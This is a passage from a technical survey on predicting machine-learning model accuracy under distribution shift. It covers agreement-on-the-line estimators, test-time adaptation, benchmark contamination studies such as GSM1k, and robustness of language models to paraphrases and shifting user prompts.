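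ID worst-group accuracy did not reliably predict OOD worst-group accuracy. However, the comparison used only five random seeds per dataset, all with the same hyperparameters, so it doesn't show whether a wider range of models would form a line. The strength of the shift did predict OOD accuracy well, with R-squared values of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97. This relation describes how one kind of model gets worse as the shift grows, so it can help a developer decide when a model is no longer safe to use, but not which of two models to choose.

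The toolkit also allows a partial check on the misspecification argument. If poor benchmarks were the main reason that specialised algorithms rarely beat ERM, those algorithms should do much better than ERM when the shortcut reverses. ERM's average worst-group accuracy on the reversed data was 57%. Discarding training examples until source and outcome were unrelated raised it to 65%, so avoiding the shortcut does improve accuracy on this test. But IRM reached only 59%, CORAL 58% and Group DRO 57%. Misspecified benchmarks are therefore unlikely to fully explain why these algorithms rarely beat ERM.

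## Can accuracy on a new distribution be estimated without labels?

A developer who knows the line for a particular shift can estimate a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. But fitting the line requires labelled OOD data to measure the OOD accuracies of several models. A hospital about to adopt a tumour detector may have thousands of its own slides but no labels for them. If it had labels, it could measure the detector's accuracy directly.

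In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to fit the line without OOD labels. Two models agree on an image if they give the same answer, right or wrong, so measuring their agreement rate doesn't require labels. Baek and colleagues plotted each pair of models as a point, with agreement on ID data on the horizontal axis and agreement on OOD data on the vertical. Where accuracy was on the line, these points also lay close to a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. They called this pattern agreement on the line.

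The table gives slopes and intercepts on the probit scale, with the figure for accuracy first and the one for agreement second.

| Shift | Slopes | Intercepts | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.84 and 0.86 | −0.22 and −0.21 | 0.999 and 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.77 and 0.84 | −0.29 and −0.23 | 0.999 and 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.95 and 0.97 | −0.31 and −0.27 | 0.997 and 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.83 and 0.87 | −0.23 and −0.24 | 0.995 and 0.996 |
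| Satellite images, later years | 0.95 and 0.95 | −0.16 and −0.12 | 0.998 and 0.995 |
| Camera traps, new cameras | 0.70 and 0.41 | −0.04 and −0.09 | 0.738 and 0.424 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.37 and 0.38 | 0.05 and 0.08 | 0.263 and 0.226 |

CIFAR-10.2 is the only one of the first five where the difference in slope is statistically significant. The difference also matters in practice. For a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy, the accuracy line gives 75.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 and the agreement line gives 80.2%.

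The match between the accuracy and agreement lines is surprising because the definitions don't imply it. Accuracy is a model's agreement with a perfect classifier, whereas agreement here is measured between two imperfect models. Researchers already knew that two training runs of one network often disagree on about as many ID examples as either gets wrong. Baek and colleagues found that the lines match even for pairs with different architectures, whose agreement rate does not equal their accuracy. The match seems to be specific to neural networks. On CIFAR-10 with fog, the accuracies of random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers fell on the same line as the networks' accuracies, but their agreement rates fell on different lines.

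### From agreement to an estimate

The simpler of the two algorithms that Baek and colleagues propose, ALine-S, works as follows:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled ID data.
2. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on ID data and on unlabelled OOD data.
3. Apply the probit transform to the agreement rates and fit a straight line to them.
4. Check that the points lie close to the line. If they don't, the estimates are unreliable.
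5. Put each model's ID accuracy into the line and convert the result back to a percentage.

Suppose the agreement line has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.3. A model with 90% ID accuracy has a probit accuracy of 1.28. Its estimated probit accuracy on the new distribution is 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.3 = 0.85, which converts to an accuracy of about 80%.

ALine-S gives the same estimate to any two models with equal ID accuracy. When the slope is positive, it also ranks models exactly as their ID accuracies do, so it adds nothing to the choice between them. The second algorithm, ALine-D, also uses how far each pair lies from the agreement line. For models h and h′ and a fitted slope a, it assumes that

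average OOD accuracy of h and h′ = their OOD agreement + a × (their average ID accuracy − their ID agreement),

with every quantity on the probit scale. Each pair of models supplies one such equation, and the algorithm finds the OOD accuracies that fit all the equations best. It needs at least three models.

For example, suppose models S, T and U each have 90% ID accuracy and the line is the same as before. T and U agree on the OOD data as often as the line predicts, but agreement is 0.08 probits lower than predicted for both pairs that include S. Solving the equations assigns the whole shortfall to S, which lowers its estimated OOD accuracy by 0.16 probits, from 80% to 76%. The estimates for T and U stay at 80%.

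### Estimates from a model's confidence

Most other methods need only one model and use its confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. The simplest method estimates accuracy as the model's average confidence on the OOD data. This estimate is too high when the model is overconfident, as models often are under a shift. Difference of confidences (DoC) instead measures how much average confidence drops from the ID data to the OOD data and subtracts that drop from ID accuracy.

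Average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses labelled ID data to set a confidence threshold. If the model is right on 90% of ID examples, the threshold is set so that 90% of ID examples have confidence above it. The estimated OOD accuracy is the share of OOD examples with confidence above the same threshold.

These methods can give quite different estimates. Suppose a model with 90% ID accuracy has an average confidence of 95% on ID data and 88% on OOD data, and 75% of the OOD examples exceed ATC's threshold. The estimated OOD accuracy is then 88% using average confidence, 83% using DoC and 75% using ATC.

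Baek and colleagues compared their algorithms with these methods and with plain agreement, which uses the OOD agreement rate as the accuracy estimate. They ran the confidence methods with and without a standard recalibration on ID data and reported the better result, which favours those methods. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Shift | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | DoC | Plain agreement |
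|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 3.87 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 7.64 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 11.50 | 6.70 |
| Satellite images | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 2.60 | 8.99 |
| Camera traps | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 5.02 | 7.35 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 13.57 | 6.79 |

Where accuracy is on the line, ALine-D is barely better than ATC, and it is worse on ImageNetV2. Its lead over ATC is much larger on the last two shifts, where accuracy is not on the line. Average confidence did slightly better than ALine-D on the camera traps, however, with an error of 4.46 points. ATC also tends to fail for models with low OOD accuracy. The main advantage of the agreement method is that users can see without labels when accuracy may not be on the line. On Camelyon17, for example, the agreement points scatter widely.

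These errors are easier to judge against those from a small labelled sample. If a model is right on 80% of OOD images, estimating its accuracy from 250 randomly chosen labelled images gives an average error of about two points, and using 40 gives about five. An estimate from agreement therefore replaces a few hundred labels at best. That is useful when each label takes a pathologist's time or the data change every month, but a user who can get a few hundred labels will usually do better to collect them.

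Baek and colleagues applied the method to a single training run, using the agreement between saved checkpoints instead of training many models. Their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2.

### Why disagreement follows a line

*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* studies the same random-feature networks as Tripuraneni and colleagues did. They predict a number, so disagreement here means the average squared difference between two networks' predictions. Suppose that both networks train on the same m examples and each has its own n random features, with n larger than m and no penalty on the weights. For large networks and datasets,

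ID disagreement = C × m/(n − m)

OOD disagreement = C′ × m/(n − m).

The ID and OOD errors of these networks were A + B × m/(n − m) and A′ + B′ × m/(n − m). The paper proves that C′/C equals B′/B, so the disagreement and error lines have the same slope. But the disagreement line passes through the origin, while the error line has an intercept of A′ − (B′/B) × A. If A is 0.1, A′ is 0.3 and the slope is 1.5, that intercept is 0.15, so OOD errors estimated from the disagreement line will all be 0.15 too low. The theory therefore explains the matching slopes that Baek and colleagues observed, but not the matching intercepts.

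The slopes still match if the two networks differ in both their random features and their training samples, but disagreement does not follow a line if they share random features and differ only in their training data. The linear relation becomes approximate when there is a penalty on the weights, and it disappears when there are fewer features than examples.

In experiments with real images, disagreement between random-feature networks followed a linear trend on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of a smaller ImageNet, and Camelyon17, but the networks' errors showed no clear linear trend on the last two. The paper attributes this to concept shift, which doesn't change the models' predictions and so cannot affect disagreement. In earlier results for deep networks on Camelyon17, both accuracy and agreement were scattered. A linear trend in agreement is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that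 accuracy also follows a linear trend.

### Fine-tuned foundation models

When a shift lowers accuracy, agreement between models can fall to match only if the models make different mistakes. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model may be too similar to do so. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests what makes them different enough. The researchers trained many linear classifiers on the features of a single CLIP model and varied one thing at a time: the random initial weights, the order of the training examples, or which 10% of them each classifier received.

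Agreement followed a clear line in all three cases, but that line matched the accuracy line only with random initial weights. In the other two cases, it lay closer to the diagonal, which leads to accuracy estimates that are too high. On CIFAR-10-C, the average error of ALine-D was about 15% of the true accuracy with random initial weights and 36% to 37% in the other two cases.

The paper offers no theory for this, but a plausible reason is that training changes a linear classifier's weights only in directions that occur in the training features. The weights keep their initial values in every other direction. OOD images may vary in those other directions, which would make classifiers with different initial weights disagree, but not classifiers with the same initial weights.

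Random initial weights also worked best for fully fine-tuned language models, but by a smaller margin. Fine-tuning every weight lets the runs diverge more. The method fails for pretrained models that have not been fine-tuned. The main comparison also excluded shifts on which agreement had an R-squared of 0.95 or less.

### Adapting the model first

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model using the unlabelled test data. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each feature using a mean and variance stored during training. The simplest method, BN_Adapt, replaces the stored values with the mean and variance of the test images. Another method, TENT, also adjusts the scaling weights in these layers to make the model's predictions more confident.

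Developers use test-time adaptation to raise OOD accuracy. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* that it also strengthens the linear relationship between in-distribution and OOD accuracy, and the corresponding relationship for agreement. On Camelyon17, TENT raised R-squared from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement. On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, both values rose from below 0.4 to almost 1.

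The Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues may explain why networks tested on noisy CIFAR-10 images show the line only after adaptation. In that model, the line is exact when a shift changes only the scale of the class means and of the noise. Kim and colleagues compared the features that networks compute from clean and noisy CIFAR-10 images, just before the final layer. Without adaptation, the cosine similarity between the clean and noisy versions averaged 0.69 for the class means and 0.75 for the covariances. BN_Adapt raised these to 0.99 and 0.97, so the remaining change was almost entirely one of scale. The Gaussian formula then predicted a slope of 0.751, close to the measured 0.758, which further supports the model.

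This can work even when adaptation leaves a large accuracy gap. On one of ImageNet-C's noise corruptions, adapted models still lost about 40 points of accuracy but lay close to a line.

Straighter lines usually gave better estimates. With TENT, the average error of ALine-D fell from 13.5 points to 2.3 on Camelyon17 and from 5.9 to 0.8 on CIFAR-10-C. It fell less on ImageNet-C, from 6.0 to 4.6, and stayed at about 3 points on camera traps. These estimates are for the adapted model, so they don't help a user who has to deploy the original one. The straightening seems to depend on changing the features. A method that adapts only the final layer gave an R-squared of 0.80 for accuracy and 0.46 for agreement on the noisy CIFAR-10 images.

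Adaptation methods are sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which are hard to tune without labels. Because models adapted with different settings mostly fell on one line, Kim and colleagues chose the model with the highest ID accuracy. On Camelyon17, the chosen model was on average 0.6 points less accurate than the best one. On ImageNet-C, however, choosing the learning rate this way lost 9.7 points, because models adapted with very small learning rates did not fall on the line.

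### A comparison on 29 datasets

Developers of these estimators have tested them mostly on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, often with corrupted images. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares ten estimators on 29 OOD datasets, using 1,444 trained models. Besides ATC, DoC and agreement on the line, the ten include neighbourhood invariance, which checks whether a prediction stays the same after small changes to the image. Confidence optimal transport (COT) measures the distance between the model's predicted labels on the new data and the true labels on ID data, and COTT adds a threshold. Each of the other four summarises the model's predictions or features in a single score.

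Many of these scores are not accuracies, so Yu and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies on each dataset. The table averages these correlations for each kind of shift. The last column covers three datasets, including Waterbirds, on which the OOD data consist of the group where models do worst.

| Method | Corruptions (4 datasets) | Other shifts (22 datasets) | Worst groups (3 datasets) |
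|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the line | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| ATC | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| COTT | 0.91 | 0.73 | −0.85 |
| Neighbourhood invariance (images only) | 0.75 | 0.59 | −0.32 |
| Average of all ten | 0.63 | 0.42 | −0.05 |

The four best methods all do worse on the 22 mostly natural shifts than on corruptions, and the averages include some complete failures. Agreement on the line had a correlation of 0.996 on ImageNetV2 but −0.64 on Camelyon17, where it tended to rank worse models higher. On Terra Incognita, none of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.44.

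Accuracy estimates probably fail on the worst groups because a spurious feature makes models confidently wrong. In a dataset of celebrity portraits, most blond people are women, and models confidently label blond men as not blond. To check whether small group size alone was the problem, Yu and colleagues tested five methods on each class of PACS separately. The average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79. COTT is also limited by its assumption that label frequencies change little.

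A rank correlation doesn't measure how far the estimates are from the true accuracies. The comparison of the ten methods also omits the simplest one, ranking the models by ID accuracy, so it doesn't show how much the unlabelled data improve on that ranking.

Newer estimators have not changed this picture much. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses the raw scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities, since the conversion discards information. It did best on subpopulation shifts in product reviews, with errors of about 1 point against 2 or more for the other methods, but ATC was clearly better on CIFAR-10-C. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's answers with a blend of the model's own predictions and CLIP's. The average error was 6.53 points, against 6.72 for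 COTT, and it rose to 7.32 when another foundation model replaced CLIP.

### What unlabelled data leave open

Unlabelled data contain no information about which answers are correct. A classifier trained to distinguish native from invasive species in America will still confidently label grey squirrels "native" when it is used in England, where they are invasive. Other models with the same training will agree, so confidence and agreement will both wrongly suggest that the answer is right.

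Suppose the same inputs could be labeled in two ways, and a model would be 90% accurate under one labeling and 60% under the other. An estimator that doesn't use OOD labels gives the same estimate in both cases, so it must be off by at least 15 points in one of them. Every method therefore needs an assumption about the shift. ATC assumes that the share of examples above its confidence threshold still matches the model's accuracy, and the ALine algorithms assume that ID and OOD accuracy follow the same line as ID and OOD agreement between models.

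Accuracy can be estimated without such assumptions by labelling new examples. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) restates the standard result that the number of labelled examples needed is proportional to ln(1/δ)/α², where α is the permitted error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With the usual constant, about 740 random labelled examples are enough to estimate any model's accuracy within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Halving the permitted error requires four times as many.

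Talwar's own theorems concern labelled examples that the model may have trained on, a common worry with models trained on web data. Two models that have both memorised the test set give identical answers on it, even if one is right on all other inputs and the other is wrong on all of them. Talwar proves that an evaluator who has only those answers can evaluate a model accurately only when a limited number of distinct inputs make up most of the distribution. For 1,000 such examples to always give an average error of at most five points, 1,000 or fewer distinct inputs would have to account for at least 90% of the distribution. Questions to a transit agency's chatbot might come close to this because many passengers ask the same thing, but photographs almost never repeat exactly.

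Letting the evaluator run the model on fresh unlabelled inputs does not fully solve the problem. If several labelling rules fit the labelled examples, a model could follow any one of them, and the evaluator could not tell from its answers whether that rule was the right one. Talwar proves that in that case the evaluator's error cannot shrink to zero, however many unlabelled inputs are available.

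An evaluator can use unlabelled inputs to detect memorisation when the correct rule has a known structure. Suppose each input is a string of bits, and its label records whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. Adding two strings bit by bit, without carrying, gives a third string whose label follows from the labels of the first two. The evaluator can therefore derive an answer to a test question from the model's answers to other inputs, then compare it with the known label. The method works for a few mathematical families of rules like this one, but no such structure is known for photographs of animals or tumours.

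## Does the relation hold for language models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from images. Researchers can run the same kind of test on a language model trained for one task on one labelled dataset, because that dataset determines what counts as in-distribution. SQuAD, a reading test from 2016, is a well-studied example. The model gets a Wikipedia paragraph and a question, and has to pick out the words in the paragraph that answer the question. The usual score, F1, measures how much the chosen words overlap with people's answers.

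Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, built four new test sets for SQuAD. They followed the original procedure closely and changed only the source of the paragraphs. They then tested more than 100 models submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard over several years.

| Source of new paragraphs | Average loss in F1 | Slope of the line | R-squared |
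|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 points | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 points | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 points | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon product reviews | 17.4 points | 1.36 | 0.89 |

These lines use plain F1 scores. Using the probit scale improves the Amazon fit to 0.94 and also changes what the steep slope seems to mean. The last column of the next table gives the loss in probits, calculated from the scores.

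| | SQuAD | Amazon | Loss in points | Loss in probits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 | 0.59 |
| BiDAF with two additions | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 | 0.57 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 | 0.58 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 0.57 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 | 0.75 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 | 0.24 |

Four of the five models lose almost exactly the same amount in probits, so the better ones are not clearly more robust. The exception is XLNet, which had the highest SQuAD score. If it had lost as much as the others in probits, it would have scored about 86 on Amazon, four points above its actual score. It also lost nearly 10 points on the New York Times, far more than similar models did, so a line that fits 100 models well can still predict the next one's score poorly.

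The last row gives the scores of research team members, who answered about 1,000 questions from each test set. Their scores fell much less than the models' did, as people's scores also did on ImageNetV2, so the new questions are not simply harder.

The slope of 0.92 on new Wikipedia paragraphs reflects a larger drop for XLNet (2.7 points) than for BiDAF (0.7 points). Even a very good reader probably can't score quite as high on the new set, since people also lost 2.7 points without any tuning to the old test. Slight overfitting could also produce this slope, but it is a less likely explanation. Miller, Krauth and colleagues found no evidence of adaptive overfitting.

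### Fine-tuned and prompted models

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested more than 350 models, with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters, on SQuAD and 15 other question-answering datasets. The 15 included the four new SQuAD sets and sets drawn from English exams from China, film plots and medical articles.

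The fully fine-tuned models followed a single trend, regardless of architecture or size, when their SQuAD scores were plotted on the logit scale against their average scores on the other 15 datasets. Two training methods designed for robustness made no noticeable difference, nor did methods that train only a small share of the weights.

Zero-shot models lay well above this trend, as did models that used in-context learning, in which the prompt includes a few solved examples but the weights stay fixed. The best fine-tuned model beat the best in-context model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, yet the two did about equally well on the other datasets. For some GPT models, raising the number of fine-tuning examples from 16 to 1,024 lowered effective robustness.

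Zero-shot CLIP behaved similarly, and the same doubt applies here, because a low SQuAD score may reflect only a lack of training on SQuAD. Averaging over 15 datasets may also hide some where the trend fails.

### Tasks where the line bends

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argue that earlier language benchmarks used shifts that were too mild. A model they fine-tuned on Amazon reviews told positive from negative reviews with 90.9% accuracy on Amazon and 92.7% on IMDb film reviews. They built a suite called BOSS from datasets that differ more from the training data and cause larger drops. The same model scored 47.4% on one of these datasets, DynaSent, which includes sentences that people wrote to fool models.

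BOSS covers five tasks, each with one ID dataset and three OOD datasets. Yuan and colleagues varied the size of the model, the length of training, the amount of data and the number of weights that training could change. They found several kinds of relationship:

- **A rising line** for sentiment analysis, for finding names in text, and for most of the toxic-comment datasets.
- **A rising line with a bend** for question answering. OOD scores grew slowly at first, then quickly once ID scores were high.
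- **A V shape**, mainly for natural language inference, with OOD accuracy falling before it rose.
- **A falling line** from CivilComments to AdvCivil, a set of comments that an automated attack had altered to fool a classifier.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the bend appears because models learn shortcuts first and the real task later. It could also come from the choice of scale, since they plotted plain scores rather than probits. Their question-answering model scored 93.1 on SQuAD and 51.2 on a set of adversarial questions, a loss of about 1.46 probits. If every model lost that much, one with 50 on SQuAD would score 7 on the adversarial set, and one with 80 would score 27. The adversarial score would then rise by about 0.7 points for each SQuAD point between 50 and 80, and by about 1.8 points between 80 and 93. A plot of plain scores would therefore show a bend even though the relation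 is a straight line in probits.

The V shape needs similar caution. In the example that Yuan and colleagues highlight, OOD accuracy stays between about 28% and 38%, and guessing among the three answers would give 33%, so the models had barely learned the OOD task. The falling line is more clearly a reversal, but it comes from a test set that, much like CIFAR-10-Neg, was built to defeat a classifier.

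The suite also included general-purpose models. With no examples in its prompt, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about five points lower than the fine-tuned model on the Amazon reviews (85.6%) but 27 points higher on DynaSent (74.5%). Yuan and colleagues warn that it is unclear which datasets are OOD for such a model, because it may have seen them in pretraining. They regard only temporal shift as certain, and testing it requires data published after the model's training data ends.

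### What is in-distribution for a model trained on the web?

The usual definition of ID accuracy assumes a known training set for the task. Developers of general-purpose models train on a large part of the public web, and commercial ones often do not disclose their sources. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this makes it harder to distinguish familiar data from unfamiliar data. A public benchmark might be a representative sample of tasks the model was trained on, a test unlike its training data, or text it has memorised, including the answers.

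A more practical question is whether a model's score on a public test predicts its score on fresh questions of the same kind. Suppose a model can solve a share f of fresh questions and has memorised a share m of the public test, picked at random. Its public score is then

m + (1 − m) × f.

If a model has memorised 20% of the public test questions (m = 20%), it scores 76% on that test if it solves 70% of fresh questions, and 44% if it solves 30%. Memorisation adds more to a weak model's score than to a strong one's. If every model has memorised the same share, their scores still lie on a rising line and the ranking is unchanged. The ranking becomes unreliable when some models have memorised much more than others. A model with m = 0 that solves 75% of fresh questions would rank below the model that solves 70% with m = 20%, despite being better.

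*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) checked 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and found signs that 13.8% of them had leaked into training data. It estimates that this raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, depending on the category. The rate was 66.7% in philosophy, but the figures for single subjects are very uncertain because the sample averaged only nine questions per subject.

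### A new arithmetic test

In 2021, OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of word problems that need only grade-school arithmetic. By 2024 the best models scored above 95% on it, and many researchers suspected that some of the problems had leaked into training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from language models.

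The team tried to make the new problems as hard as the old ones. The writers saw examples from GSM8K and had to produce problems with a given number of steps. The team then discarded problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's. When other people tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new set is probably no harder.

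The largest drops on the new problems were about 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on them at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, lost little or nothing. Differences of this size can reorder models with similar scores, but not models whose scores are far apart.

Even the models with large drops in accuracy had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model with over 25 times as many parameters.

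Memorisation seems to explain only part of the losses. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more accuracy, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest losses assigned the text a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models lost very little even though their public training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on very similar problems or kept the version of a model that scored best on the benchmark. The second practice is the adaptive overfitting that Recht and colleagues looked for in image classifiers.

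### Newer comparisons

Writing a fresh test is expensive, so many researchers use cheaper checks. *Test of Time* (2025) describes two. In the first, researchers rewrite public questions and measure how much scores fall. Such studies have consistently found a drop. In the second, they compare scores on questions published before and after the end of a model's training data. This requires no rewriting, but the later questions may also differ in difficulty.

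Model rankings can be very stable when questions are reworded. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 public models on 3,691 questions in their original and reworded forms. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. Models that had been deliberately contaminated changed rank sharply, so the check could detect severe cases. But a model contaminated with the reworded questions moved only three places, so rewording can miss models that have memorised more than the exact text.

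*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. Across 20 benchmarks, some of these models could reproduce whole test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. Giving no credit for these questions substantially lowered some scores and changed the ranking.

That correction can lower a score too much, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. In the earlier example, the model that solves 70% of fresh questions scores 76% on the public test. Without credit for the fifth of the questions it memorised, it would score 56%, which is further from 70% than the inflated score is. The changed ranking proves that leakage differs between models, but it does not show how they would rank on fresh questions.

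*CoEval* (2026) shows a complete reversal in an experiment. The researchers trained a very small, half-billion-parameter model to memorise 200 public science questions, then compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on those questions and on 100 new ones.

| Model | Public questions | Fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before memorising | 62.5% | 53% |
| Small model after memorising | 100% | 74% |
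| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 81% |

The small model went from 15.5 points ahead to 7 points behind on the fresh questions. With only 100 of these questions, the 7-point difference could be due to chance, but the 22-point swing is too large for that. Memorising the questions also raised the model's score on fresh ones by 21 points, so the training taught it something useful. The experiment shows how far deliberate memorisation can distort a comparison, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

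Because exposure varies widely between models, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises against subtracting the same average correction from every public score. It recommends recording each model's public score, its score on a matched fresh test, and the uncertainty of both. A small gap with a wide margin of error means only that the test was too small to show whether the public score is inflated.

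### Do results on one OOD test carry over to another?

A model may face many shifts after release, so it would help if success on one OOD test implied success on others. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* tests whether it does with the partial correlation described earlier, which correlates the parts of two OOD scores that ID accuracy does not predict.

When the predictions from ID accuracy follow straight lines, there is a simple formula. If r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two OOD scores with ID accuracy, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other, then

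partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

Suppose ID accuracy has a correlation of 0.9 with accuracy on each of two tests (r₁ = r₂ = 0.9). If the correlation between the two tests, r₁₂, is 0.81, the partial correlation is zero, and ID accuracy accounts for the whole relationship between them. If r₁₂ is 0.9, the partial correlation is 0.47. If r₁₂ is 0.7, the partial correlation is −0.58, so models that do better on one test than their ID accuracy predicts tend to do worse than predicted on the other, despite the high raw correlation.

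The researchers fine-tuned seven models from two open families, OPT and OLMo2, on natural language inference. The models had 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. Each was trained on at most 128 examples from either the MNLI or the SNLI dataset. At several points during training, they tested the model on that dataset and on seven others, including HANS.

The partial correlation between two OOD tests followed no stable pattern and could be strongly positive for one model and negative for another. The correlations were not stronger in larger models and did not clearly depend on the training dataset. One OPT model trained on SNLI scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%, so either score alone would have been misleading about the other.

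The result is of limited use for choosing between models, because each correlation compares checkpoints from a few short training runs of a single model. The smaller models also stayed close to chance on several tests. The unpredicted parts of those scores are probably mostly noise, which would make the correlations unstable even if real differences in robustness carried over from test to test.

### Rewording the questions

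People rarely phrase a question exactly as a benchmark does. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) compared 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and on five paraphrases of each question, written by GPT-4o mini.

Most models did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 models scored lower, five scored about the same and one scored higher. The ranking changed little. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. Without ties, this means that more than 95% of pairs kept their order.

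Lunardi and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of questions to which a model gives the same answer in all six wordings. On average, models changed their answer at least once on 15% to 30% of questions. The correlation between accuracy and consistency was 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters and −0.51 among smaller models.

Broken models probably account for much of the negative correlation. Six of the small models have almost identical scores on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, which suggests that they chose the same option nearly every time. Such a model is perfectly consistent but no more accurate than chance. Collapsed classifiers also distorted the results on census data, but there they created a positive trend.

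Model rankings are less stable when the instructions change than when only the question does. *What Distribution Shift Looks Like in Everyday LLM Use*, an article from the research group TAIRC, summarises a 2024 study by Mizrahi and colleagues that tried more than 5,000 instruction paraphrases on 20 models. The article reports that, on 15 of the 25 tasks in the main analysis, at least two wordings gave negatively correlated rankings. These are the most extreme pairs among many, so a typical change of wording will matter less. But a developer who tests every model with a single prompt can't tell whether that prompt is typical.

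In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that a model becomes consistent almost automatically once it has mastered a task. They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, changing the input in 24 ways, such as paraphrasing it, using different examples or adding random text. Average performance explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency.

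High accuracy alone would produce some consistency. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each variation, independently of the others, would be right on all 24 for only 48% of questions. On film reviews, where the models scored between 95% and 97%, they gave the same answer to all the variations for 81% to 94% of reviews, so their errors were evidently concentrated on a few difficult reviews.

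The 92.4% figure combines easy and hard datasets, so it has the same weakness as the pooled trend in tabular data. Within one dataset, accuracy can be a poor guide to consistency. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two of OpenAI's open models differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. The evidence supports Ashury-Tahan and colleagues about which tasks a model is likely to handle consistently, but not about which of two similar models to trust.

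### New users and new requests

All these tests keep the task the same, but after a model is released, people also start asking for different things. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They created 192 settings in which the training and test prompts came from different months, user groups or places.

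The researchers fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts and answers from each training group. They compared each resulting model with a rival trained on prompts like those in the test, and GPT-4o judged which model gave the better answer. The table also includes MAUVE, a measure of how similar the training and test prompts are. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96.

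| Test prompts from | MAUVE | Lost to the rival | Beat the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later months | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Other groups of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Other places | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The 73% "performance drop" in the paper's abstract is the average of the three loss rates, not a fall in accuracy. A model whose answers were always slightly worse than its rival's would lose every comparison, so the figure does not measure how much worse the answers were.

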